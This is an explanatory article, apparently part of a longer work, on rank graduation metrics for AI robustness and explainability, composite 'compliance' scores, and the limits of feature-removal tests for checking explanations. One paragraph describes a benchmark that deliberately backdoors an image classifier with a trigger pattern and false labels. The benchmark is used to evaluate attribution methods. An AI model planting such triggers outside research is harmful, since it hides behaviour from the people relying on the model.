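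## Can one formula score both robustness and importance?

One formula can score both robustness and importance, because robustness tests and feature removal each compare a model's predictions before and after a change. The rank graduation metrics measure how well the predictions keep their original order after the change. A score of 1 means the order is unchanged, and a score of about 0.5 means the new order is unrelated to the original. The formula ignores any shift that keeps the order. Its value also depends heavily on the perturbation, so a pass mark means little without the details of the test.

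### Three curves and a ratio

Golnoosh Babaei, Paolo Giudici and Emanuela Raffinetti, statisticians at the University of Pavia, proposed the metrics in *A rank graduation box for SAFE AI* (2025). SAFE stands for security, accuracy, fairness and explainability. They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe inequality. The curve plots the share of total income earned by the poorest person, then by the poorest two, and so on.

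Suppose a model gives four cases the predictions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a perturbation makes the second and third cases swap ranks. In this example, the three curves that Giudici and Raffinetti (2024) describe in *RGA* all add up the original predictions, but in different orders.

| Curve | Order of adding | Share of the total after 1, 2, 3 and 4 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | smallest first: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 |
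| Dual Lorenz | largest first: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Concordance | as the altered predictions rank the cases: 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 |

The concordance curve always lies between the Lorenz curve and the dual curve. It coincides with the Lorenz curve if the order stays the same and with the dual curve if the order reverses. The score is the total gap between the dual and concordance curves, divided by the total gap between the dual and Lorenz curves. In the example these totals are 0.9 and 1.0, so the score is 0.9.

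Write $y_1 \le \dots \le y_n$ for the original predictions in ascending order, and $y_{\pi(i)}$ for the original prediction of the case that the altered predictions put in place $i$. The score simplifies to

$$RG = \frac{\sum_i i\,y_{\pi(i)} - \sum_i i\,y_{n+1-i}}{\sum_i i\,y_i - \sum_i i\,y_{n+1-i}} = \frac{29-20}{30-20} = 0.9.$$

The formula uses the values of the original predictions but only the order of the altered ones. Swapping two cases therefore lowers the score more if their original predictions were far apart. If the first and last cases swap places instead of the middle two, the score drops to 0.1.

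In a random ordering, each place holds the mean prediction of 2.5 on average. The first sum is then 2.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 25, and the score is (25 − 20)/10 = 0.5. The same holds for any list of predictions, because the average sum is always halfway between the ascending and descending sums. Another way to write the score makes this plain:

$$RG = \frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\text{cov}(\text{original predictions, ranks of altered predictions})}{\text{cov}(\text{original predictions, their own ranks})}.$$

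Statisticians call the ratio on the right a Gini correlation. It is 0 when the two orderings are unrelated, which makes the score 0.5. A tester who reads the score as a percentage, with 0 as total failure, will therefore think that a model that has completely lost its ordering is half robust.

### One formula, different pairs

The choice of the two lists determines what the score measures.

| Metric | First list | Second list |
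|---|---|---|
| RGA (accuracy) | actual outcomes | predictions |
| RGR (robustness) | original predictions | predictions on perturbed inputs |
| RGE (explainability) | predictions with all features | predictions with one or more features removed |

Like other prediction shifts, RGR and RGE don't require correct answers. Their formula is used in the third step of the four-step recipe from the start, measuring the difference between outputs. The average shift could also score both robustness and importance, so the rank graduation metrics are special only in how they measure that difference.

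Proponents of these scores cite several advantages. Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti, in *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, point out that the scores share a statistical basis, work with any machine-learning method and express results as percentages of an ideal. Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025), in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, emphasize their use for outputs that have an order but no natural distances, such as credit ratings. Nobody can say whether the step from AAA to AA is as large as the step from B to CCC, so an average shift in ratings would depend on the numbers the tester assigned to the letters.

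Giudici and Raffinetti also describe a case where the type of output is a choice. A government deciding on restrictions during an epidemic could predict tomorrow's number of infections, or only whether the number will exceed a limit. The usual accuracy measures for these two predictions are on different scales, but RGA works for both. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one.

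The argument from ordinal outputs is the most convincing, because the obvious alternative, subtracting one output from another, isn't an option there. The argument from a common scale is weaker. RGR and RGE measure the shift in ranking on the same scale, but they don't put the sizes of the perturbations on a common scale. A model could have an RGR of 0.9 under slight noise and an RGE of 0.9 after losing one feature out of twenty, even though those two changes aren't comparable.

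RGE also can't explain why one applicant was rejected, because it depends on the ranking of predictions and a single prediction can't be ranked. It describes the model's reliance on variables over a whole dataset.

### When the order survives but the predictions don't

Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that comparing ranks may not be ideal when the output is continuous. They also mention that the Lorenz curve requires non-negative values, although this is easy to get round, because adding the same constant to all the original predictions leaves the simplified formula unchanged. As a complement to the rank-based scores they propose one based on R-squared, the usual measure of how much variation a regression explains:

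$$R^2_* = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \hat y_i^*)^2}{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is an original prediction, $\hat y_i^*$ the altered one and $\bar y$ the mean of the observed outcomes. If that mean is 2.5, the two scores compare as follows.

| Altered predictions (originally 1, 2, 3, 4) | Rank graduation score | R-squared score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
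| 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 for every case | 0.5, averaged over ways of breaking the ties | 0 |
| the original values in random order, on average | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | −3 |

Halving every prediction leaves the rank graduation score at 1. The squared shifts add up to 7.5 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 5, so the R-squared score is 1 − 7.5/5 = −0.5.

Which result is more useful depends on how people use the predictions. A lender that always approves the 100 safest applicants needs only their order, but the lender with a fixed cut-off of 0.25 needs the values. Suppose four applicants have estimates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and a faulty data feed raises each by 0.20. The lender with the cut-off now declines all four instead of two, so the flip rate is 50%, but RGR is still 1 because the order hasn't changed.

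Babaei and Giudici computed both scores for a linear regression that predicts salary growth among a bank's employees. They perturbed all the inputs by swapping the top 5% and the bottom 5% of the observations. RGR was 0.7621 and the R-squared score was 0.0389. They attribute the gap to rank-based statistics being more robust. The gap looks smaller when each score is compared with its own baseline. An RGR of 0.7621 is about halfway between a random order (0.5) and a perfect one, while an R-squared score of 0.0389 is about what the model would get if it predicted the mean for everybody.

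They also conclude that the model has a low degree of robustness, in line with the small sample. The severity of the perturbation is a simpler explanation. Take a model that just outputs the value of one normally distributed feature. Exchanging the top and bottom 5% moves a tenth of the cases from one extreme to the other, which gives an RGR of about 0.65 and an R-squared score of about −0.7, however large the sample is. A model that copies its input isn't fragile in any useful sense, but the salary model did better on both scores. The low figure mostly reflects that the predictions followed when the test swapped very high values with very low ones.

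### Which way does RGE run?

The formula gives 1 when the two lists have the same order, so a high RGE should mean that removing the feature made no difference and the feature is therefore unimportant. The proponents' publications and software are inconsistent on this.

In safeai, a newer Python package, higher values mean that the model preserves its predictions better after a removal, according to the package's *API Reference*. An older package, safeaipackage, uses the opposite direction. According to its Python Package Index page, PyPI's *SAFE AI*, an RGE of 1 marks a feature with a high contribution and an RGE of 0 a feature with none. Babaei and Giudici follow the older convention. The first column below shows their results for a model that predicts whether an employee's salary has doubled. The second column converts those results to the newer direction, assuming that the packages differ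 in nothing else.

| Feature removed | RGE as importance | RGE as preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.3329 | 0.6671 |
| Time in the company | 0.1386 | 0.8614 |
| Gender | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| Minority status | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |

A reader who used the wrong convention would conclude that minority status is the most important feature. The reference point also changes to 0.5 on the importance scale, which is the score for a removal that destroys the ordering. Age's score of about one third therefore means that it accounts for about two thirds of the ordering. A removal that reversed the ranking would score 1.

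The R-squared version has the same problem within a single paper. Babaei and Giudici write that a score of zero means a negligible contribution, but their printed formula has the same form as the one above and gives 1 when nothing changes. The results they report match the text, since age scores 0.0001 in the salary-growth model and they call it irrelevant. So they must have reported the ratio of the two sums without subtracting it from 1.

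This confusion can reach the people who rely on the scores. Giudici's slides, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, show a sample report that AI agents wrote about a lending model. The report gives gender the highest explainability score, 0.1673, and race the lowest, 0.0001. The agents interpret the score for race as "a lack of understanding of the influence of this feature". As a measure of importance, it means that removing race hardly changed the ranking of applicants. Many lenders would welcome this result, although correlated features may still carry the same information as race.

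Even the basic formula has versions that give different scores. Giudici's slides and *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers* (Chen, Giudici and colleagues, 2026) define the score as 1 minus the ratio of a distance between two cumulative distributions to the Gini index. Taken literally, this compares the two lists of predictions without matching them case by case. Reversing the predictions 1, 2, 3, 4 leaves the same four numbers, so the distance is 0 and the score is 1. Halving them produces an average distance of 0.25, which equals the Gini index of the original list, so the score is 0. The concordance formula gives the opposite results, 0 for the reversal and 1 for the halving. The safeai code avoids the problem by measuring the distance between the Lorenz and concordance curves.

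A tester can find out which direction a package uses by giving it two identical lists and seeing whether it returns 1 or 0.

### From curves to a compliance score

An RGR applies to one strength of perturbation. Giudici and Vasily Kolesnikov extended the approach in 2026 by repeating the test at increasing strengths and taking the area under the resulting curve. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, summarise the three areas. AURGR tracks the ranking of predictions as the perturbation grows, AURGE tracks it as more features disappear, and AURGA measures how accuracy deteriorates as parts of the ranked data drop out. The first two are

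$$\text{AURGR} = \int_0^1 RGR(p)\,dp, \qquad \text{AURGE} = \int_0^1 RGE(p)\,dp,$$

where $p$ is the strength of the perturbation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or the share of features removed.

With an area score, the tester doesn't have to choose a single perturbation strength, but strengths that may never occur get equal weight. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) mainly perturbs the data by swapping high and low values, up to the point where the whole lower half of each feature has changed places with the upper half. A model that follows its inputs will then correctly rank the cases roughly in reverse, but its RGR will be near 0, lower than that of a model whose predictions barely change.

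The combined score also counts a high AURGE in a model's favour, so it rewards models whose ranking changes little when many features are removed. This is useful if data are often missing, but it has little to do with whether anyone can understand the model. The lender's two-feature formula is about as easy to explain as a model can be, yet removing both features destroys its ranking.

To get one number, Sokolov and colleagues take 21 points on each of the three curves and form all 9,261 combinations of one accuracy, one explainability and one robustness value. They average the three values in each combination and then average the results. The method allows different ways of averaging the three values. For values of 0, 0.6 and 0.6, the arithmetic mean is 0.40, the geometric mean is 0 and the root mean square is 0.49. A fourth rule, TOPSIS, scores a combination by how close it is to an ideal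 point compared with a worst point.

They tested the score on the German credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. The table shows 95% confidence intervals.

| Averaging rule | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 0.699 (0.678 to 0.725) | 0.721 (0.701 to 0.746) |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603 to 0.661) | 0.672 (0.646 to 0.700) |
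| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492 to 0.567) | 0.601 (0.567 to 0.632) |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357 to 0.406) | 0.415 (0.394 to 0.438) |

The same logistic model scores from 0.380 to 0.699 across the four rules. With a pass mark of 0.6, it would pass under the first two rules and fail under the other two, and in every case the whole interval would be on one side of the mark. More test data would make each result more certain, but the results would still contradict each other. The comparison between the models is more consistent, since the random forest does better under all four rules.

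Replacing the curves with single values changes the score even more. Elsewhere in the paper, Sokolov and colleagues scored the same logistic model on the same 300 test cases by the geometric mean of one RGA, one RGE and one RGR value, using random noise as the perturbation. The model scored 0.913, compared with 0.535 for the geometric mean over the curves.

All of these averages, except the geometric mean when a metric is zero, also let a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another, so an accurate model can score well overall despite poor robustness. Using the lowest of the three metrics as the score would prevent this. Sokolov and colleagues consider that option but warn that the usual confidence intervals become unreliable when two metrics are nearly tied for lowest.

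### What the confidence intervals cover

The three metrics are computed on the same test cases, so their errors are correlated. If many of the 300 cases happen to be easy to rank, several metrics may be too high at once. Sokolov and colleagues account for this with a paired bootstrap. They draw 300 cases at random from the test set, with replacement, recompute all three metrics on that draw, and repeat 2,000 times. The 2,000 results show how uncertain each metric is and how strongly the errors are correlated.

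Treating the metrics as independent gives an interval of the wrong width. For small errors,

$$\frac{\text{correct width}}{\text{width assuming independence}} = \sqrt{1 + 2\sum_{k<l} u_k u_l\,\rho_{kl}},$$

where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between the errors of two metrics and $u_k^2$ is the share of the variance, under independence, that comes from metric $k$. Since the metrics all raise the score, positive correlations make the independent interval too narrow and negative ones make it too wide.

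For the eight scores in the table, the mistake was small. Assuming independence made seven of the intervals too wide, by at most 3.1% of the correct width, and one too narrow, by 1.3%. Some of these differences were within the margin of error.

The mistake was much larger when they multiplied the scores of two models tested on the same cases, as an assessor might do for a system in which one model's output goes to another. The logistic model scored 0.913 and the random forest 0.906, with a correlation of 0.712 between their errors. The product is 0.827, with a correct interval of 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gives an interval of 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. If the pass mark were 0.79, the narrow interval would wrongly indicate a clear pass, because the correct interval extends below the mark. No agents interacted in this example, but the researchers also simulated a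 pipeline that checks an AI agent's actions before and after they happen. There the correlation was 0.314, and assuming independence made the interval 11% too narrow.

In the simulated pipeline, treating the three metrics as independent also made the intervals for individual models 12% to 20% too narrow, a larger error than the one from combining two models. Those scores used one value of each metric, with random noise as the perturbation. For scores based on the curves, the intervals were 2.5% to 21.8% too narrow under random noise. When the perturbation swapped high and low values instead, the error was at most 5.4% in either direction.

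Even the sign of a correlation can depend on the perturbation. When RGE and RGR were calculated from the average heights of their curves, the correlation between their errors for the logistic model was +0.535 under random noise and −0.137 under a swap of high and low values. With a simpler estimate of RGE, based on removing one feature at a time, it was +0.597 under a single draw of noise and −0.208 under the swap. These correlations are across random draws of test cases for one fixed model, so they don't show whether explainable models tend to be robust.

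In simulations with a known true score, the paired intervals contained it 94% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Intervals that ignored the shared data contained it between 80% and nearly 100% of the time. The paired method therefore works, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of test cases. For the logistic model, the scores from the highest and lowest averaging rules differ by 0.319, four to seven times the width of any of its intervals, so a report that gives only a score and its interval leaves out most of the uncertainty.

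Sokolov and colleagues propose issuing each score with a certificate that records the model, data, perturbation, averaging rule, correlations and an expiry date. They also suggest three verdicts instead of two. A model passes if its whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, but the choice of threshold still needs to be justified.

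### What would a pass mark mean in law?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Neither article names a robustness or explainability metric or sets a minimum score.

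These duties are not yet in force because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

No standard that the proponents cite prescribes a rank graduation score either. Babaei and Giudici themselves matched their metrics to the steps of ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risks. The standard advises organisations to compare risks with acceptance criteria but does not set those criteria. The metrics also appear in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but the OECD states there that it has not vetted or endorsed the entries. According to the catalogue's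 description, the metrics require outputs that people can interpret, though the formula contains no such requirement.

*Multi-Dimensional Model Integrity and Responsibility Assessment Index and Scoring Framework* (2026) proposes a competing score that combines explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and sustainability into one number for models that use tabular data. Without a common standard, developers could choose whichever index gives their model the best result.

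The term "compliance score" is therefore misleading, and so is "full compliance", which Babaei and Giudici use in *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence* (2025) for a perfect result. Sokolov and colleagues more carefully describe the score as a statistical composite and let the operator set the threshold according to its risk appetite. But a regulator has no reason to accept a threshold just because the operator is comfortable with it.

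The thresholds used so far have little justification. The agents' report in Giudici's slides describes an RGA of 0.6875 as above "the acceptable threshold of 0.6", but gives no reason for setting the threshold there. Random predictions score 0.5, so a model at 0.6 is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking. Babaei and Giudici suggest deriving thresholds from statistical tests, such as the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two sets of forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance. Such a test can show that a shift is real, but not whether it is small enough to tolerate.

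A fixed mark would also treat the same model differently depending on who applies. Suppose the lender's applicants all have the same utilisation, and their incomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000. Recording errors with a standard deviation of 500 move the estimates by 0.025, compared with a spread of 0.10 between applicants. For normal distributions the score is

$$RGR = \tfrac12(1+r), \qquad r = \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.10^2+0.025^2}} = 0.970,$$

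where $r$ is the correlation between the original and altered estimates. That gives an RGR of 0.985. At a branch where incomes have a standard deviation of only 500, $r$ falls to 0.707 and RGR to 0.854. The model and the errors are the same, and an applicant with a given income has the same chance of a wrong decision at either branch. Yet a pass mark of 0.9 would approve the model at the first branch and reject it at the second, because small errors reshuffle people more easily when their incomes are close together.

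A requirement that regulators could defend would start from the harm. For the lender, it might allow recording errors of a known size to change no more than 2% of decisions, and require testing on the lender's own applicants. If the lender funds a fixed number of loans, RGR could usefully supplement this limit. For transparency, the documentation could list the features with the largest effect on the ranking, provided that it also states the direction of the scale and how the tester removed the features. Neither requirement depends on averaging the two results into one number.

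## Can removal tests check whether an explanation is right?

Removal tests can show that removing the features an explanation picks out changes the prediction, but this doesn't establish that the explanation is right. The usual test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the prediction falls. The prediction may fall because the altered input is unlike anything the model was trained on. Tests that differ only slightly also often give different explanations the best score. The tests have also done poorly when researchers already knew what the model's predictions were based on.

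### Deleting the top features

To draw a deletion curve, the tester removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and queries the model after each removal until none are left. The curve plots the output against the share of features removed. A small area under the curve is evidence for the explanation. An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better.

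*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature example that can be used to work through the tests. Suppose the features are four faults in a loan application, and the output is the model's score for declining it, scaled so that an application with all four faults scores 1.

| Faults present | Score |
|---|---|
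| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 0.05 |
| 2, 3 | 0.35 |
| 3, 4 | 0.30 |
| 1, 4 | 0.25 |
| one or none | 0 |

Explanation A gives the four faults attributions of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Deleting them in that order lowers the score from 1 to 0.40, 0.30, 0 and 0. With straight lines between these points, the area under the deletion curve is

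$$\frac14\left(\frac{1+0.40}{2}+\frac{0.40+0.30}{2}+\frac{0.30+0}{2}+0\right)=0.30.$$

Three other common tests use a set $R$ of top-ranked features or the attributions $\phi$ themselves:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } R),$$

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

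If an explanation is right, removing the features it marks as important should lower the output, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those features should nearly maintain the output, so sufficiency should be low. In the formula for infidelity, $I$ is a random change to the input. The attributions should predict how far the output moves in response, so infidelity should be close to zero.

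Explanation B gives the faults 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and explanation C gives them 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15. Here $R$ contains the top two faults, and infidelity removes one fault at a time.

| Test | A | B | C | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | A |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 | B |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 | C |
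| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
| Infidelity (low is good) | 0 | 0.064 | 0.070 | A |

All of these results are correct. An applicant who can correct only one fault should follow A and correct fault 1, which lowers the score to 0.40. An applicant who can correct two should follow C, which lowers it to 0.05. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so testers have to decide what the claim is before choosing a test, and justify that decision by how people will use the explanation.

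The results of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can differ even more. Under the earlier "or" rule, for the applicant with both a missed payment and a court judgment, an explanation that names only one of them gets a perfect score for sufficiency and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness.

### Did the prediction fall because the input looked strange?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much masking alone can reduce a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs masked the same way reached 63.53%. The masked photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, but the original network couldn't use it.

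Masking can even raise the output. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out part of a field in an aerial image, and the model's confidence that the image showed agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99. In a deletion test, this rise would count against an explanation that had correctly pointed to the field.

The baseline value also favours some explanations over others. Blacking out a dark pixel hardly changes it, so a test with a black baseline rewards explanations that point to bright pixels. According to *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020), explanations tuned to such a test often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark dog. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion and insertion depends heavily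 on the baseline.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual version of this objection is too weak. When a finished model's output falls after a tester replaces some features, the replacement clearly caused the fall. They object instead that the size of the fall depends on things an explanation should not reflect. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and the tester removes a word by substituting a blank marker. Each score then depends on the model's output for the marker, which never appeared in training. The random starting weights and the training settings largely determine that output, so training the model again could change every score.

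### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they:

1. scored every pixel in every training and test image;
2. replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour;
3. trained five new networks from scratch on the altered training images;
4. measured their accuracy on the altered test images.

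The best method is the one that lowers accuracy most. The test compared 18 methods on three collections of photographs with two controls that do not use the model: a random choice of pixels and a simple edge detector.

Three widely used gradient-based methods did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three collections and at every level of removal. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. Two variants did far better than random. Both add noise to the image many times, then one takes the average square of the resulting attributions and the other takes their variance.

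The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data supports the reply. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked them in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the 12 uninformative features. With retraining, it held until those 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had made a bad ranking look good. But their formula adds a shared random disturbance to all 16 features, and a linear model can use the 12 to subtract the disturbance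 from the other four. The original model almost certainly relied on all 16, so the test without retraining correctly reflected the model's use of the 12, while ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could predict the label without them.

Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if an explanation marks exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

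The shape of the removed area can affect the result of a removal test even when it has nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. They then blurred the maps produced by various attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the result of ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81.

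This weakens ROAR's most encouraging result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Some of the two variants' advantage over removing random pixels may therefore come from removing compact areas, and random rectangles would have been a fairer control.

Song and colleagues also give a simple counterexample with two independent yes-or-no features, of which only the first determines the label. A rule that always ranks the first feature highest gets the best possible ROAR score, whichever feature the explained model uses.

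### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues hide random features during the original training, so they can test an explanation on the same model it explains. They add a copy of each text with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden and its label unchanged. This makes masked inputs resemble the training data.

This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets, but raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points compared with ordinary training. It also reduced the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search from 55.78 to 31.62 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Hase and colleagues explain that when masked inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find some set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A higher score for an ordinarily trained model is therefore no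 reason to think its explanations are better.

The method can test a single explanation, whereas ROAR needs explanations for a whole dataset. However, the method requires the developer to have trained the model this way.

### The smallest change that flips the prediction

Hsieh and colleagues avoid removal altogether. They look for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the predicted class $c(x)$ while altering only the features in a set $S$:

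$$\epsilon_S = \min_{\delta}\|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad c(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\notin S.$$

If an explanation has found the important features, a small change to them should flip the prediction. It should take a large change to the other features to flip it while the important ones are held fixed. The tester can repeat both measurements for the top one, two or more features, plot the size of the change needed against the number of features, and take the area under each curve.

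For the lender's original applicant, whose estimate is 0.05 above the cut-off, reversing the decision would take a rise of 1,000 in income alone or a fall of 0.25 in utilisation alone. If the standard deviations of the two features are 2,000 and 0.25, these changes are 0.5 and 1 standard deviation. Income needs the smaller change, so it is the more important feature here. The tester needs a way to compare a change in income with a change in utilisation, but doesn't need a baseline. If the standard deviation of utilisation were 0.5 instead, the two features would tie.

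The method can also find features that matter because they are absent. In a white handwritten "2" on a black background, some of the black areas matter because adding strokes there would turn the digit into a 0, 8 or 9. Deletion with a black baseline can't detect this, because those areas are already black.

Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is infeasible for modern neural networks, so Hsieh and colleagues use an adversarial attack. The attack finds a perturbation that changes the prediction but may not be the smallest, so its size is only an upper bound on the minimum. If the attack misses smaller perturbations, important features can look unimportant. The attack also uses gradients, which a black-box tester doesn't have. Although the changes are small, they can still produce inputs that never occur in practice, so the test doesn't fully avoid the problem that led Hsieh and colleagues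 to reject removal.

### When the explanation and the test use the same removals

An explanation built by removing features has an advantage in a test that removes them the same way. Explanation A has an infidelity of zero because its attributions are exactly the shifts from removing one fault at a time, and that version of the test checks those same shifts. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the same objection to testing LIME by perturbing inputs, because the result may mainly measure how similar the test is to LIME.

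Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a credit refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this choice always gets the best score on one version of faithfulness correlation, a test that removes many different sets of factors and checks whether the output falls further when a set contains more of the named reasons. Because the method guarantees that score, the score is no evidence that the refusal notice gives the principal reasons.

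Researchers can also search for explanations that score well. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, trying random sets of words beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when both had the same limit on computation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Such an explanation is right for somebody who wants to know which removals change the output most, but its score may come from the model's odd behaviour on masked inputs.

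The same concern applies to *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 attribution methods on models that read forms, receipts and other documents, and found occlusion the most faithful overall. Occlusion replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes. Most of the study's faithfulness tests do the same, so some of occlusion's lead probably came from this similarity. A test is more informative if it removes features differently from the explanation, for example by repainting patches of a photograph if the explanation covered them with grey squares.

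### Planting the answer

*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that without true attributions to compare with, measures such as infidelity usually give only a rough idea of how one method performs relative to others. Some researchers therefore use models whose true attributions they know.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. Each split in these trees uses one pixel, so the researchers could see which pixels the tree had used for a prediction. They treated these pixels as perfect explanations and scored them with four tests. Two of the tests were the faithfulness estimate, which is similar to faithfulness correlation but perturbs one region at a time, and region perturbation, which averages the fall in the output along a deletion curve.

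| Test | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the tests are not reliable enough for real use. That may be too harsh, because the explanations they tested were not perfect in the sense the tests measure. The explanations weighted each pixel by how well its split separated the training data, not by how far the output would move if the pixel changed in this image. There is also no reason to expect an average fall in the output to equal 1. The comparison between backgrounds is stronger evidence that the tests are unreliable. Three of the four scores became much worse on textured backgrounds, where black patches stand out more, although the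 researchers derived the explanations the same way.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) train an image classifier so that they know what causes some of its predictions. They add a trigger pattern to some training images and give those images a wrong label, so the network learns to produce that label whenever the trigger is present. To test an attribution, they replace the highest-ranked pixels in an image containing the trigger with those from the clean version of the same image. This avoids both grey patches and retraining the model between the explanation and the test. But a method that finds a strong, deliberately added trigger may still fail on ordinary photographs, where the evidence is weaker and more spread out.

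*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies the idea to tests of the explanations that language models give in words. The researchers edited facts stored in the models so that they knew which explanation was faithful, then checked whether each test rated it higher. Guessing would score 0.50, and no test beat that for every model and task. The most reliable test, which paraphrases the explanation, did significantly better than guessing in five of eight measurements. No test did so on questions that required several steps of reasoning. One test cuts explanations short, and the researchers suggest that the fragments may be so unusual that the model reacts to their strangeness, as with masked photographs.

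### How often do the tests disagree?

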